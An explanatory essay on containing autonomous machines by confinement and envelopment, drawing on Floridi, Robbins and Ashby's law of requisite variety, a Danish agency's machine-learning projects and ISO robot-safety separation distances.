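# Confining and enveloping autonomous machines: the methods and their ethical costs

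## What confinement and envelopment mean, and why complex machines call for them

Confinement and envelopment are two ways of keeping an autonomous machine out of situations it cannot handle. An autonomous machine is a robot, vehicle or software system that selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Confinement restricts the machine itself by limiting where it can go, how fast it moves, how hard it pushes, or which files or accounts it can open. Envelopment arranges the machine's surroundings (the floor, the inputs, the people who work with it) so that it meets only what it can handle. A machine's envelope is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to operate. The term "containment" covers both methods.

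The usual illustration is a dishwasher, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi compares with a humanoid robot washing dishes at a sink. *AI and the path to envelopment* (Robbins, 2019) explains why the humanoid would do much worse. Once somebody has loaded the dishwasher, shut the door and picked a programme, it is a closed box containing only racks, water, detergent and crockery, and nobody expects it to sweep the floor as well. The humanoid has to cope with a whole kitchen. Robbins imagines it scrubbing his new non-stick skillet with an abrasive brush, or mistaking a tablet computer for a plate. People share the room with it, so its mistakes can hurt them. Its job is also vague, because "wash the dishes" might include collecting plates from all over the house, drying them, putting them away, telling someone that the soap is running out, or sweeping up broken glass. An owner could reasonably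 expect any of this from a robot that can do only some of it.

The dishwasher isn't the cleverer machine. It hardly counts as autonomous, because the box leaves it so few choices to make. It also leaves daily work for a person, who still has to scrape the dishes, load and unload them, and keep the wooden spoons out.

Many machines are both confined and enveloped. A measure is confinement if it changes the machine, such as a speed cap on a warehouse robot, and envelopment if it changes the machine's surroundings, such as a lane that staff keep clear for the robot. The literature uses the terms more loosely. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) counts a bar on speeding by a self-driving car as an "output envelope", though it is plainly confinement on the narrower definitions. The distinction matters mostly because the two methods burden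 different people. Confinement reduces what a machine does for its owner, while envelopment may let the machine do everything it was bought for but require the people around it to adapt.

### From a robot's reach to the world around it

The term "envelope" originally referred to a measurement of a robot's reach. An industry glossary that Asatiani and colleagues quote defines the work envelope as the set of points a robot's hand or tool can reach in all directions. Factories shade this region on their floor maps and paint stripes around it on the floor, and people stay out of it.

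In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) applied the term "enveloping" beyond the factory. He wrote that enveloping used to take two forms. Either the customer bought the robot and its envelope together, as with a dishwasher or washing machine, or a manufacturer built the envelope inside an industrial building. He argued that people had been "enveloping the world for decades without fully realising it", and he attributed the progress of driverless vehicles more to friendlier surroundings than to cleverer machines. In a later talk, *Enveloping the World*, his examples were sensors, radio tags, satellites, machine-readable documents, and financial markets in which software takes in all the relevant data and acts on it in fractions of a second.

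The word "envelope" changed meaning between robotics and Floridi's work. In robotics, it is the space an arm can reach. A longer arm has a bigger envelope, and stripes on the floor mark where people should not stand. In Floridi's sense, the envelope is what a machine requires of its surroundings, and a more capable machine needs less of it. Asatiani and colleagues describe a usage somewhere between the two, in which a robot's envelope also includes time limits, accepted tasks and required capabilities, and people adjust these as the robot runs into new problems.

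Floridi (2016), in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, argued that smart machines succeed because people make the world friendlier to them, not because the machines deal intelligently with it. His example was the industrial robot. Manufacturers build an artificial environment around it rather than turning it loose to build cars. The second half of his thesis predates general-purpose language models and now looks weak, but car factories are still designed around their robots. The case for containment requires only that a machine can meet more situations than its makers prepared it for. Floridi's description of autonomy, which he gave for robot companions, requires only "self-initiated, self-regulated, goal-oriented actions", and he thought a device with the intelligence of a toaster could manage these.

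### Where the complexity comes from

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, an early textbook on control in animals and machines, argued that large systems are often hard to control, but usually because of the variety of the disturbances, meaning the number of different things that can push the result away from what somebody wants. More parts, code or sensors don't by themselves make a machine hard to contain. A much larger dishwasher, for example, would still be easy to contain because it would face few kinds of disturbance.

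Open surroundings are the most obvious source of variety. A designer cannot list in advance everything a household might bring into its kitchen. Even a complete list would not be enough, because the right response also depends on how objects are combined. A knife beside a toddler calls for a different response than a knife in a drawer with the toddler in the next room.

Another source lies inside the machine, because a machine-learning system derives its behaviour from examples and nobody writes that behaviour down. This matters little for some models. Asatiani and colleagues point out that a decision tree can display the if-then steps it followed. Boosting the tree, a technique that improves its predictions, makes it far harder to explain, and deep neural networks are harder still. Reading the code doesn't help much either, since two systems with identical code can behave very differently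 after training on different data. Andreas Matthias went furthest, arguing in 2004 that the maker or operator of a learning machine is "in principle" unable to predict what it will do.

That claim is probably too strong. Testers can often estimate fairly accurately how often a learned system will err under conditions like those of the test. They cannot give the same assurance about different conditions, which open surroundings produce all the time. The two difficulties make each other worse.

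People and other machines add a further difficulty because, unlike the wind acting on a drone, they change what they do in response to the machine. Ashby treated this as a harder case than ordinary regulation. His model was a predator and its prey, where the threat comes as a series of moves, each of which evokes a response, and the outcome depends on the whole exchange. The same thing can happen without malice. Pedestrians who find that a delivery robot always gives way may start walking straight at it, and the robot's makers then face street conditions that their own product has changed.

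### Requisite variety and the ten-feature room

Ashby formalized the problem as the law of requisite variety. Roughly, a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that require different ones.

He derived it from a game on a table of rows and columns. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they cross is the outcome. Suppose that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so that the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different results. A regulator that sticks to one column then gets as many outcomes as there are rows. To hold the outcome steady it has to change column at every new row. With *c* columns it runs out after *c* rows, and the next row forces a new outcome on it. So a table with *r* rows and *c* columns leaves at least *r*/*c* different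 outcomes, however well the regulator plays. With variety measured in logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Ashby summed up this law as "only variety can destroy variety". He stressed that it does not depend on experiment and that no new device can overturn it, because it describes which arrangements of a table are possible.

Suppose a robot arm packs parts in a workshop, and we describe the room by ten independent yes-or-no features: whether an adult, a child or a dog is within reach of the arm; whether someone has moved the table, the shelf or the bin; whether a part is waiting; whether it is the right way up; whether the lamp is on; and whether the tray is full. These features give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations, or ten bits of variety. If the robot has 16 distinct responses, or four bits, then on Ashby's strict assumption it cannot reduce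 the number of different outcomes below 1,024/16 = 64. The owner wants exactly one outcome, in which the part is packed correctly and nobody is hurt.

The owner could buy a robot with 1,024 responses, or she could keep her old robot and change its surroundings. A barrier that keeps out adults, children and dogs, together with bolting the table, shelf and bin to the floor, fixes six of the ten features. The other four allow 2⁴ = 16 situations, and the old robot, unchanged, has one response for each. The minimum variety of outcomes, in bits, falls from 10 − 4 = 6 to 4 − 4 = 0.

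Ashby accounted for this manoeuvre, writing that the surroundings through which a disturbance acts "cannot just be abolished, but can usually be manipulated". He also contrasted two extreme ways of surviving attack. A tortoise has a shell, which leaves many kinds of blows and bites with little effect. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust, which takes eyes, training and a response for every attack. The barrier in the workshop works like the shell, whereas most research on making machines more capable aims to improve how they respond, as training does for the fencer.

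Confinement fits the scheme less neatly because its effect depends on who is regulating. If the people in the workshop are the regulators, the arm is a source of disturbance, and limiting its speed or reach removes some of the things it can do to them. But if the arm is the regulator, the same limit removes some of its possible responses, one of which might have been useful. For example, a car that cannot exceed the speed limit cannot accelerate beyond it to get out of the way of a lorry.

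The strict assumption is often false, and the law as people usually quote it is too strong, because one response often serves many situations. Ashby added a term to allow for this. If, for any given response, each outcome arises from *k* different situations, the floor falls by log *k*. With *k* = 8 in the open workshop, the robot's 16 responses could in principle bring the outcomes down to 8 instead of 64. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium, which has only two actions, raising or lowering the rate of its random movements, and still finds food and avoids poison in a complicated world. An emergency stop is useful for the same reason, since this one response is tolerable in a great many situations, though not when a vehicle is on a level crossing.

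The count also leaves out other things, most seriously how likely each situation is and how much harm it can do. Suppose the owner had instead fixed the lamp, the tray, the supply of parts, their orientation, the table and the shelf. That would also settle six features and leave 16 situations, but in eight of them a child would be within reach of the arm, so the workshop would be far more dangerous. Ashby gave a second proof using entropy, a measure that takes account of probability, so likelihood can be included. Harm enters only through the decision about which outcomes are acceptable, and Ashby assumed throughout that somebody had already made that decision.

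Counting 1,024 combinations also assumes that the room's features vary independently. In real rooms some features depend on others, which makes the owner's task easier. If the lamp is on whenever a part is waiting, for example, some of those combinations never occur. Ashby thought that regulation that looks hopeless is often possible because the disturbances are less varied than they first appear.

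Other errors run the opposite way. Whoever listed the ten features may have missed an eleventh, such as oil on the floor, which would double the 16 situations to 32. Sixteen responses are also little use to a robot whose sensors cannot tell the 16 situations apart, since a regulator can do no better than its information allows. Finally, the count describes the room at one instant. A person who has four possible moves at each of five turns can produce 4⁵ = 1,024 different sequences, so one visitor inside the barrier can bring back as many possibilities as the barrier and the bolts removed.

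The number of possible situations is a poor measure of a machine's safety, but it is more useful for deciding where to spend effort on containment. Each independent yes-or-no feature that the owner settles halves that number, so a cheap fence can do what a great deal of clever engineering can't. Which features to fence off therefore deserves more thought than how many.

### Barriers and human partners

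A physical fence works even when no one is paying attention, but many autonomous machines handle documents, speech or payments, which a fence can't enclose. Asatiani and colleagues, building on Floridi, argue that such a machine needs a human partner to maintain its envelope. This person makes sure the machine gets only suitable work and guards the correctness of its output.

Their evidence comes from a study of the Danish Business Authority, which keeps Denmark's company register. They followed eight machine-learning projects there between 2018 and 2020. One used a neural network to look for signatures on documents that companies had submitted. When the network finds no signature, a case worker checks the document. If the company asks why the agency rejected it, the case worker can say that she looked and found no signature, and nobody needs to explain how the network works. Case workers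 could also switch a model off. When they found one model's output useless, they "muted" it, and the agency's machine-learning team took it down and retrained it.

In Ashby's terms, a barrier and a human partner mostly work on opposite sides of the subtraction. The barrier lowers the variety of what reaches the machine. The person may do some of that too, by choosing the machine's inputs, but she also adds responses that the machine doesn't have, including responses to situations that nobody listed in advance. This is the great advantage of envelopment by people, but unlike fences, people get tired, look away and work slowly. Signature checking is a favourable case for the method, because a case worker can see at a glance whether the network is right. Asatiani and colleagues found that other outputs were much harder to verify. Their study shows that people can maintain an envelope of this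 sort, but they studied only one public agency, where regulations had already fixed the purpose of each system, and could not follow the arrangements over the long term. We don't know from this study whether people would keep maintaining the envelope in a firm with a backlog and a sales target.

### Explanation and built-in ethics

There are two main alternatives to containment for dealing with complex machines. One is to make the machine explainable, so that people can understand how it reaches its decisions. The great strength of this approach is that it helps the people those decisions affect. Someone who has been refused a loan deserves a reason, as Robbins says, and containing the lending software won't provide one. Explanations also help people notice when a system relies on something it shouldn't, such as an applicant's ethnic background.

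The main weakness of requiring explanations is that it may reduce accuracy. Robbins's example is software that classifies moles as malignant or harmless from photographs. It works well because it doesn't follow reasons that a dermatologist could put into words, and requiring such reasons could make it worse at finding cancers. Asatiani and colleagues treat this trade-off as a real constraint on what organisations can use. But they note that problems with limited data usually have many models of nearly equal accuracy, and that there is a good chance people can interpret at least one of them. Although they propose envelopment themselves, they advise managers to search seriously for an interpretable model before accepting an opaque one and building an envelope around it. This seems right, and it makes envelopment more of a second choice than its advocates generally suggest. Explanation is also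 limited for machines that move, because even a perfect explanation of why a robot arm hit someone does not undo the harm.

The other rival approach is to build ethical rules into the machine, but much of what is described this way is really confinement. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, which uses the philosopher James Moor's classification of ethical agents, puts a robot that stops when a person walks in front of it in the same class as the blunt plastic knife that comes with airline food. In both cases a designer has reduced the potential for harm in advance, and the device itself does no ethical reasoning.

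Winfield (2025) describes a more ambitious approach, in which a robot scores each of its possible next actions for danger before it moves. The scale runs from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous), with a collision at 4. In his worked example, the robot chooses "ahead right" from four possible actions because it has the lowest combined score. His team tried the idea on small wheeled robots and then on NAO humanoids, using other robots in place of people and a marked danger zone in place of a hole in the ground.

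This is the fencer's approach, and it can work where nobody can put up a barrier. One rule covers any situation the robot can score, so nobody has to write a separate response for each. The weakness is in the scoring, because people have to decide in advance what counts as danger and how much, and the robot needs a good prediction of what each action will lead to. Falling into a hole is a clear harm. But if a robot is helping a frail man dress on a cold morning and he refuses his jumper, it's hard to say what score that should get, or who should choose it. IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) raises the more basic objection that Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and the alternative laws that Murphy and Woods proposed, assume a robot can make moral decisions, when those decisions rest on the interdependence of human and machine.

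An engineer can combine all of these methods, and it would be odd to rely on only one for a machine that is both dangerous and opaque. Containment requires the least of the machine but more of everyone else, which raises two ethical worries. The first is that surroundings that suit machines may reduce people's autonomy, leaving them less free to live and move as they choose. Floridi warned in 2011 that people might have to adjust to their technologies because that would be the only way to make things work. The second worry is about accountability. Matthias argued that when makers and operators cannot predict a learning machine, nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does, and he called this a responsibility gap. Containment involves still more people, including those who set the limits, arranged the room or watched the screen, so when a contained machine hurts someone, it may be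 unclear which of them is responsible.

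## Finding out enough about a machine to contain it

Anyone who has to contain a machine must first find out what it is, and buyers, regulators and bystanders often can't. Floridi used envelopment to explain which machines succeed, and Robbins turned it into a standard for which machines people should accept. Robbins argues that insisting on reasons for a machine's decisions can make the machine worse, but that people can limit what it does in a particular place, and so the harm it does, without knowing how it decides. He therefore accepts an opaque machine if somebody has enveloped it, which requires knowing its training data, inputs, function, outputs and boundaries. If that person can't find these out, or can't build the envelope they call for, he holds that nobody should use the machine.

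An assessor can contain a machine without knowing everything about it. Robbins imagines a machine about which we know only that it has rotating blades and swinging hammers. That is enough to conclude that it belongs in the protected arena of a televised robot fight. An assessor who knows less about a machine has to contain it more strictly.

### The five items

Training data are the examples from which a system learned. A buyer of facial recognition software should at least find out how many faces it was trained on and how they break down by age, ethnicity and sex. Software trained only on the faces of old white men will work badly on young black women, and a buyer who knows this can test it on them first or restrict its use. An envelope can't always make up for bad training data. Robbins thinks that if predictive-policing software was trained on data biased against African Americans, its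 makers should correct the data if they can, and the police should not use the software as it stands.

Inputs are what the machine takes in while operating. Robbins counts all the readings at one moment as a single input, because their combination determines what the machine does. Listing a machine's sensors is therefore not enough to specify its inputs. For example, a program that recommends a raincoat needs data showing that it's raining, that it isn't too cold and that its user is going out.

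A machine's boundaries are the situations in which people expect it to work, and they can be physical or virtual. They determine how much of what its sensors could detect will ever occur. A robot vacuum cleaner works within one floor of a home, which its owner can check for things that will give it trouble. A robot that guides a blind person through the streets might carry similar sensors, but nobody can survey everywhere it will go. The boundaries of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, are virtual. Its input is a Go position, and nobody expects it to suggest a chess move.

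The function is what people use the machine for, and the outputs are everything it can do. For a program that only advises on jackets, these are nearly the same. A driverless car's function is to get someone from one place to another, but its outputs include every turn, swerve and touch of the brakes. If it can reach 200 miles per hour, that is also an output, whether or not any journey requires it. A loosely stated function can allow outputs that nobody wanted. If AlphaGo's function were to stop its opponent from winning, wrecking the board would count as success. A clear function also gives testers something to measure. Robbins thinks that using a machine outside a test without knowing how well it works is as wrong as using one that usually fails.

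The items matter most in combination. A drone that can fire a machine gun might be acceptable if it fires only when a user tells it to and never leaves a bulletproof room. If nobody can rule out new situations, the machine's outputs have to be harmless whatever its inputs are. AlphaGo easily meets this requirement, because it would produce only legal Go moves even if someone fed it live security-camera footage from all over the world.

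### Four machines

The mole classifier from the previous section does well on all five items. Its input is one photograph of a mole, its output is "malignant" or "not malignant", and its function is to make that classification. Its boundaries are pictures of moles. It learned from many such pictures, but mostly of fair-skinned patients, and software of this kind does poorly on darker skin. So an assessor who doesn't know how it decides can still say that a clinic shouldn't use it on darker-skinned patients until someone has tested it on them.

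Robbins's most detailed example is Cortis, a detector that listens to emergency calls and reports whether the caller's side of the line has a voice pattern associated with cardiac arrest. A correct alert may help save a life, and a false one may send out an ambulance unnecessarily. If Cortis correctly reports no arrest, the call goes on as it would have anyway. The worst outcome is that it misses a real arrest, but he argues that the patient is then no worse off than without the machine. People can weigh all four possible outcomes before switching the detector on.

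They also need to know how often each outcome happens. In an invented example, one call in a hundred involves a cardiac arrest, and a detector catches 90% of these but also raises the alarm on 5% of the other calls. In 10,000 calls it would catch 90 arrests, miss ten, and raise 495 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in six would be real. An emergency service might still want it. If it raised false alarms on 30% of the other calls, the service probably wouldn't, although the four possible outcomes would be the same.

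His imaginary triage robot looks at patients as they arrive at a hospital, talks to them, and decides their place in the queue. Its output is almost as simple as the detector's, but its inputs include anything a patient might say, show or hide, and its decision replaces a nurse's. If it underestimates how ill someone is, that person may die. Robbins accepts that it might do less harm than human triage, but thinks that proving this is "next to impossible", especially before hospitals use it. That seems too pessimistic, because a hospital could have the robot rank patients for a year, hide the rankings from the nurses making the decisions, and then compare them with what happened to the patients. This wouldn't reveal every way the robot could fail, but it would give an error rate for similar patients.

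The driverless car is his hardest case because almost any state of any road can be an input and some of the outputs can kill. He says it would need an envelope in which signs and lane markings send signals to the car, so that mud or fog couldn't hide them. Pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers would have to stay off the road, and the car couldn't leave the area prepared for it.

### The dilemma

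People know roughly what envelope a driverless car would need, but building it is too expensive or isn't plausible. With digital assistants, people don't know enough to design an envelope at all. In May 2018, a woman reported that her Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, had recorded a private conversation with her husband and sent it to one of his employees. Amazon said the device had misheard parts of the conversation as a series of commands. Other owners could learn little from this about how to prevent a similar incident, since they didn't know which sounds could trigger the device or everything it could do. Robbins concludes that regulators, users and bystanders should not accept machines with either problem.

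I think his conclusion is too strong where it rests on cost, because he assumes people must build a full envelope around the machine as it is. The maker can also confine the machine, reducing what it does until the envelope becomes affordable, though what remains may not be worth buying. A shuttle that travels at walking pace around one business park has few dangerous outputs and narrow boundaries, so it needs far less of the road-building he describes. He is more persuasive about ignorance, but people can often learn what they need by testing the machine or making the manufacturer disclose more, so ignorance is a reason for delay rather than a permanent ban.

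### The whole machine or its parts

A driverless car contains many learning systems that use one another's outputs. One system might count the people in the cabin from a photograph, and its own inputs, outputs, function and boundaries are clear. An assessor who examined each system separately could find that they all had good envelopes even though the car as a whole had none. Robbins argues that the whole car should be judged, because its passengers experience turns and braking rather than a camera's reports. Each component also needs an envelope, but the component's user is the carmaker.

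This seems right, though sound components can still combine badly. Suppose a camera system reports a cyclist's position accurately but a third of a second late, as its documentation states, and the braking system expects current positions. Each works as described, but the car brakes late. The connections between components therefore need their own assessment. Carmakers can at least do this, but in a house where a lock, a heating system and a speaker come from different companies, it may be nobody's job. Loke (2019), in *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things*, pointed out that connected devices can increasingly cooperate, and that their makers may have to update them remotely over years of use. An update may change a machine's outputs within months of its assessment.

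An assessor can also learn little about harm from a list of outputs without knowing what people do with them. AlphaGo's moves are harmless because they affect only the game. "No jacket" is harmless advice in a town but dangerous for a hiker going up a mountain. The same problem weakens the claim that a patient is no worse off when the detector misses a cardiac arrest, which holds only if call handlers ignore the detector's silence. If they come to find the silence reassuring, they may question callers less closely than they used to, and then the patient is worse off. This worry is plausible, because *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which organisations relied too heavily on decision systems that were giving wrong answers, and in which supplying explanations did not reliably stop this. An assessor should therefore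 trace what people do in response to each output.

### General-purpose models and agents

Robbins admitted that his standard excludes general artificial intelligence. A general machine would do many different tasks, accept unlimited inputs and produce many kinds of output, so nobody could specify it in the way he requires. In 2019 he thought this exclusion did not matter, because such a machine was not coming soon. He compared worrying about general AI to discussing the ethics of eating unicorn meat, since robots had only just learned to open a door.

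That reply no longer works. He had in mind a machine that outperforms people at nearly every task, and whether one exists is still disputed. But the general machine was impossible to envelop because its tasks, inputs and outputs were so broad, and a machine can have that breadth without outperforming anyone. By 2026, general-purpose language models that have it are in everyday office use, and software agents built on them also read files, run programs and send messages for their users.

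Keeping the exclusion and rejecting all of these systems would be consistent, and he was willing to reject Tesla's "autopilot" on the same grounds. But his own jacket adviser suggests a better answer. It may take in voices, faces, weather data and anything else useful, and this matters little because its only possible outputs are "jacket" and "no jacket". A firm could likewise use a language model only to sort incoming letters into two trays. The model would still accept any text, but it would have two outputs and a function that people could test. The assessor would then evaluate the firm's whole system, with the model as one component.

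Even here, a firm that rents a model usually can't find out in detail what data the model was trained on, and for a model so broad, the details might not help much in predicting how it handles letters. The firm has to test it on real letters instead.

Agents are harder to fit in. An agent that can only read one calendar and propose a meeting time has a short list of outputs. If a user lets an agent run any command on her computer, the assessor can write that permission in one line, but it covers more actions than anyone could list. Many of this agent's inputs, such as emails and web pages, also come from strangers, some of whom may be trying to misdirect it. Such an agent fails the rule that open inputs require harmless outputs. So the exclusion still applies to general-purpose agents with wide permissions, but I don't think it applies to narrow uses of general-purpose models.

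The people who use these systems seem to do much of the narrowing. Alcaras and Ricci (2025), in *Configuration Work*, followed language models in everyday work for seven months. They use "configuration work" to mean the labour of making a generic system usable for a particular professional task. In the terms used here, the workers are supplying a function and some boundaries that the product lacked, and their employer may not know it. Cohen and Zalmanson (2025), in *Why Generative AI Isn’t Formalized (Yet)*, drew on a field study at a large technology company and found that people often take up generative AI without governance or oversight by managers. Wu-Gehbauer and Rosenkranz (2025), in *Between Enablement and Control*, studied three projects in which a large enterprise built its own systems. They found that developers both encouraged and restricted what users could do, and did so differently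 for broad and narrow uses.

### How one agency did it

The Danish Business Authority study shows in more detail what happens when an organisation sets limits deliberately. Asatiani and colleagues held 21 interviews with 14 people between August 2018 and October 2020, including everyone in the agency's machine-learning team. One of the researchers also worked at the agency, first as a consultant and later as a doctoral student in a post half funded by the agency. He worked on site about every other working day and kept diaries. The researchers also read project records and checked the code repository to see which model each project actually used.

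The agency has about 700 staff, and companies file about 292,000 annual statements with it each year. Most of the eight projects helped case workers check filings, for example by estimating the probability that a new company was fraudulent or that an auditor's statement contained a violation. The machine-learning team built prototypes with the case workers, a steering committee decided which ones to use, and outside consultants ran them. Nobody at the agency was following Robbins. The researchers noticed the resemblance only after sorting their interview material twice. They then used his five items to organise the rest, which changed the items from things to know about a machine into things to build.

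The clearest boundary came from a test of the signature-checking network. An outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, and it classified the picture as a signed document. The network had been trained only on scans and photographs of black-and-white documents, and its output for anything else was unpredictable. The team added a filter to remove pictures that weren't of paper documents before they reached the network. More generally, the agency preferred many small systems with one simple task each, and connected them loosely so that an error in one would be less likely to spread. Case workers could also raise or lower the threshold at which some models flagged a case.

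The agency decided against models that keep learning from new data while in use. Staff trained a model to a certain level and accepted that it would not improve until they retrained it. This prevented the model from changing without anyone noticing, but it could become outdated as the world changed. One case worker recalled an old fraud that had involved many bakeries. He said that looking for bakeries no longer made sense because those businesses were now selling flowers or making computers.

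In the project that read identity documents, companies' representatives photographed their papers in any light and against any background, and the software, which the agency had not written, gave very bad results on these images. The team discovered that the software was sensitive to the angle of the picture and got more reliable readings by rotating the images. The models' outputs included probabilities, which helped case workers see which files needed attention. Staff also sent case workers the cases where it was harder to tell whether the model was right.

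Asatiani and colleagues found no discussion of limits on function, probably because regulations had already fixed what each system was for. Their example of such a limit is the Amazon Echo, which they describe as restricted to a small set of domestic activities. Robbins complained of nearly the opposite, that the Echo's owners couldn't tell what its functions were.

All of this took staff time. Data scientists and case workers met regularly to review each model's performance and any new kinds of filing, and the case workers also evaluated the models and helped retrain them. The study describes the work as time-consuming but does not estimate its cost. One case worker said that training a model had taught him a lot about how it behaved.

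The agency managed all this without specialist theory, but the study is weak evidence that the envelopes worked. The researchers relied on staff accounts and one colleague's observations, and did not compare error rates with and without the limits. A senior manager arranged the early interviews, which may have made the accounts more favourable, although the researchers interviewed people at several levels to counter this. An envelope can also end where outsiders use the machine's output. In one project, outside consultants used the bankruptcy predictor to find companies in distress, and the agency was not responsible for what they did with it.

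### Checking the description against the work

Later work on this approach comes mostly from the same circle of researchers, so it adds less independent confirmation than the number of publications might suggest. Penttinen, in *How To Realize Efficiency From AI Without Compromising Control and Safety*, recommends the approach to public bodies in particular, and lists a 2024 paper he co-wrote on using envelopment for data security.

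The most useful later study for an assessor is by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, who interviewed 11 people about three projects to learn how data scientists and an organisation's staff come to understand each other. One project was a system to warn nurses in an Australian emergency department that a waiting patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The designers meant it to support an existing routine, in which nurses checked patients' data on a screen and walked round the waiting area to look for changes. During development, the team learned that the nurses were too busy with paperwork and other patients to make these rounds. An assessor who relied on the hospital's official process to describe the machine's surroundings would have counted the rounds as a safeguard when they weren't happening.

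People's judgement of outputs can be just as unreliable. At an American conglomerate, a system checked whether contractors' written policies met the firm's safety standards. The team compared an early version with a human expert in a blind test. She had developed the assessment criteria and thought she was probably one of the best at applying them, but the test revealed mistakes in her judgements. If the firm had treated her answers as correct, it would have counted some of the system's right answers as errors.

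### A record for the assessor

The record below therefore adds to the five items the version, the consequences of each wrong output, who maintains the limits, and the evidence that the description is true. It is filled in for the Danish signature checker from the account by Asatiani and colleagues, with the checks and the decision added.

The entry that needs the most care is the one for unsigned documents that the network judges to be signed. When the network misses a signature, a case worker looks at the page and corrects the mistake. But one person at the agency said that a document the network judged to be signed received a code meaning that everything was okay. The study reports that a case worker always verifies a model's suggestion. An assessor should watch case workers do this to see whether they open the documents with this code.

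| Entry | Signature checker, Danish Business Authority |
|---|---|
| Machine and version | Neural network with a document filter in front of it, as of the 2018–2020 study; version number unknown |
| Function | Speed up the check that a company-formation document has a signature |
| Training data | Scans and photographs of black-and-white documents; number and variety unknown; no learning while in use |
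| Inputs | One image of a document |
| Boundaries | Company-formation documents sent to the agency; the filter removes other pictures |
| Outputs | Three probabilities: physical signature, digital signature, no signature |
| If "no signature" is wrong | Case worker sees the signature and accepts the document; a few minutes lost |
| If "signed" is wrong | Agency may register a company on an unsigned document, unless a case worker opens it |
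| Who maintains the limits | Case workers evaluate the model and can mute it; the machine-learning team retrains it; outside consultants run it |
| Checks on this description | Watch case workers handle both kinds of result; submit test images, including some that aren't documents |
| Still unknown | Error rates for each output; how often the filter lets a wrong picture through |
| Decision | Acceptable while a case worker checks both kinds of result; not acceptable as the sole check; reassess after retraining or a change in the documents |

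## Restricting what a machine can do

Once an assessor knows what a machine can do, the most direct way to contain it is to prevent some of those actions. A designer can do this with a steel fence, a speed limit, a geographic boundary, a small program that overrides a large one, or a list of permissions. The methods later in this list leave the machine more freedom but rely more on sensors and software working as intended.

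### Fences and interlocks

A fence around an industrial robot is partly envelopment, but the interlock on its gate is purely confinement. The interlock is a switch that cuts power to the arm's motors when someone opens the gate. With both in place, the arm can't hit anyone outside the fence, whatever program it is running. The installer only needs to know how far the arm reaches, how quickly it stops and what it might throw, so a fence suits machines that nobody understands well.

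The stopping time matters because a person can walk through the gate while the arm is still moving. If the arm takes 0.6 seconds to stop and people walk at 1.6 metres per second, someone can cover nearly a metre in that time, so the gate has to be at least that far from the arm's reach. The fence also has to withstand the impact of anything the gripper might release at speed.

Fences fail mostly when people have a good reason to be inside them, such as teaching a robot arm new movements, clearing jams or replacing worn parts. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, deals with this through operating modes. According to the American standards body ANSI, the 2025 edition calls for a selector that staff can lock in each position, such as a key switch, and sets separate requirements for automatic running and for manual running at reduced and high speed. If a technician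 locks the robot in manual mode and takes the key in with her, a colleague can't restart production while she is beside the arm unless he has a spare key.

If the line stops every time someone opens the gate, production pressure gives staff a reason to wedge the gate's switch shut. The fence then no longer protects anyone who goes through the gate, because the machine keeps running.

### Speed, distance and force

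A firm that wants a person and a robot to work at the same bench can't put a fence between them. In 2016 the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set out how they could share a space, and ISO has since merged it into the main standard, ISO 10218. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) describes the two parts of the revised standard, one for manufacturers and one for the integrators who build an arm into a working installation. The component maker IDEC explains that the revision divides robots into two classes by mass, maximum force and maximum speed, and sets the required level of safety for each class. The Robot Report lists cybersecurity among the new requirements, insofar as it affects safety. This is sensible, because an intruder who can change a speed limit in software can remove the protection without touching the robot.

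One way of sharing a space is to have sensors track the gap between person and arm, and to stop the arm before the gap gets too small. ISO/TS 15066 calls the smallest acceptable gap the protective separation distance. It is the sum of how far the person walks before the arm has stopped, how far the arm travels while the system reacts, how far it travels while braking, and some allowances. The allowances cover errors in the measured positions of person and robot, and how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor registers it. If the person walks at speed *w*, the arm moves at speed *r*, the system reacts in time *t*, the arm brakes steadily for time *b*, and the allowances add up to *A*, then

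*S* = *w*(*t* + *b*) + *rt* + ½*rb* + *A*

The factor of one half is there because an arm that brakes steadily averages half its starting speed. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the specification assumes that the person is moving straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. The table shows the calculation for two arms, each with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds.

| | Arm at 1 m/s, stops in 0.3 s | Arm at 2 m/s, stops in 0.6 s |
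|---|---|---|
| Person walks | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m |
| Arm moves while the system reacts | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| Arm moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.60 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Protective separation distance | 1.19 m | 2.22 m |

The person's walking makes up at least half of each total. Better brakes shorten both the arm's travel and the person's walk, which falls by 16 centimetres for every tenth of a second cut from the stopping time. These totals assume steady braking. If the faster arm held nearly its full speed until the last moment, it would travel almost 1.2 metres while stopping, and the separation distance would be about 2.8 metres. A careful integrator measures the stopping distance with the heaviest load the arm will carry.

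If the arm can reach one metre from its base in every direction, people must stay out of a circle of about 15 square metres while it works at full stretch at the lower speed. At the higher speed, the circle covers about 33 square metres, which is a large part of a small workshop.

Slowing the arm saves this space but reduces output. If each part takes six seconds of movement at the higher speed and four seconds of gripping and waiting, the arm handles 360 parts an hour. At half the speed, the movement takes about 12 seconds and output falls to 225 parts. The firm could instead run the arm fast and stop it whenever someone comes within 2.22 metres. If each visit stops the arm for 15 seconds, it would take 90 visits an hour to lose as much output as the slower speed does. The fast arm is therefore the better choice where people rarely come near, and the slow one is better at a bench where somebody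 is nearly always within two metres.

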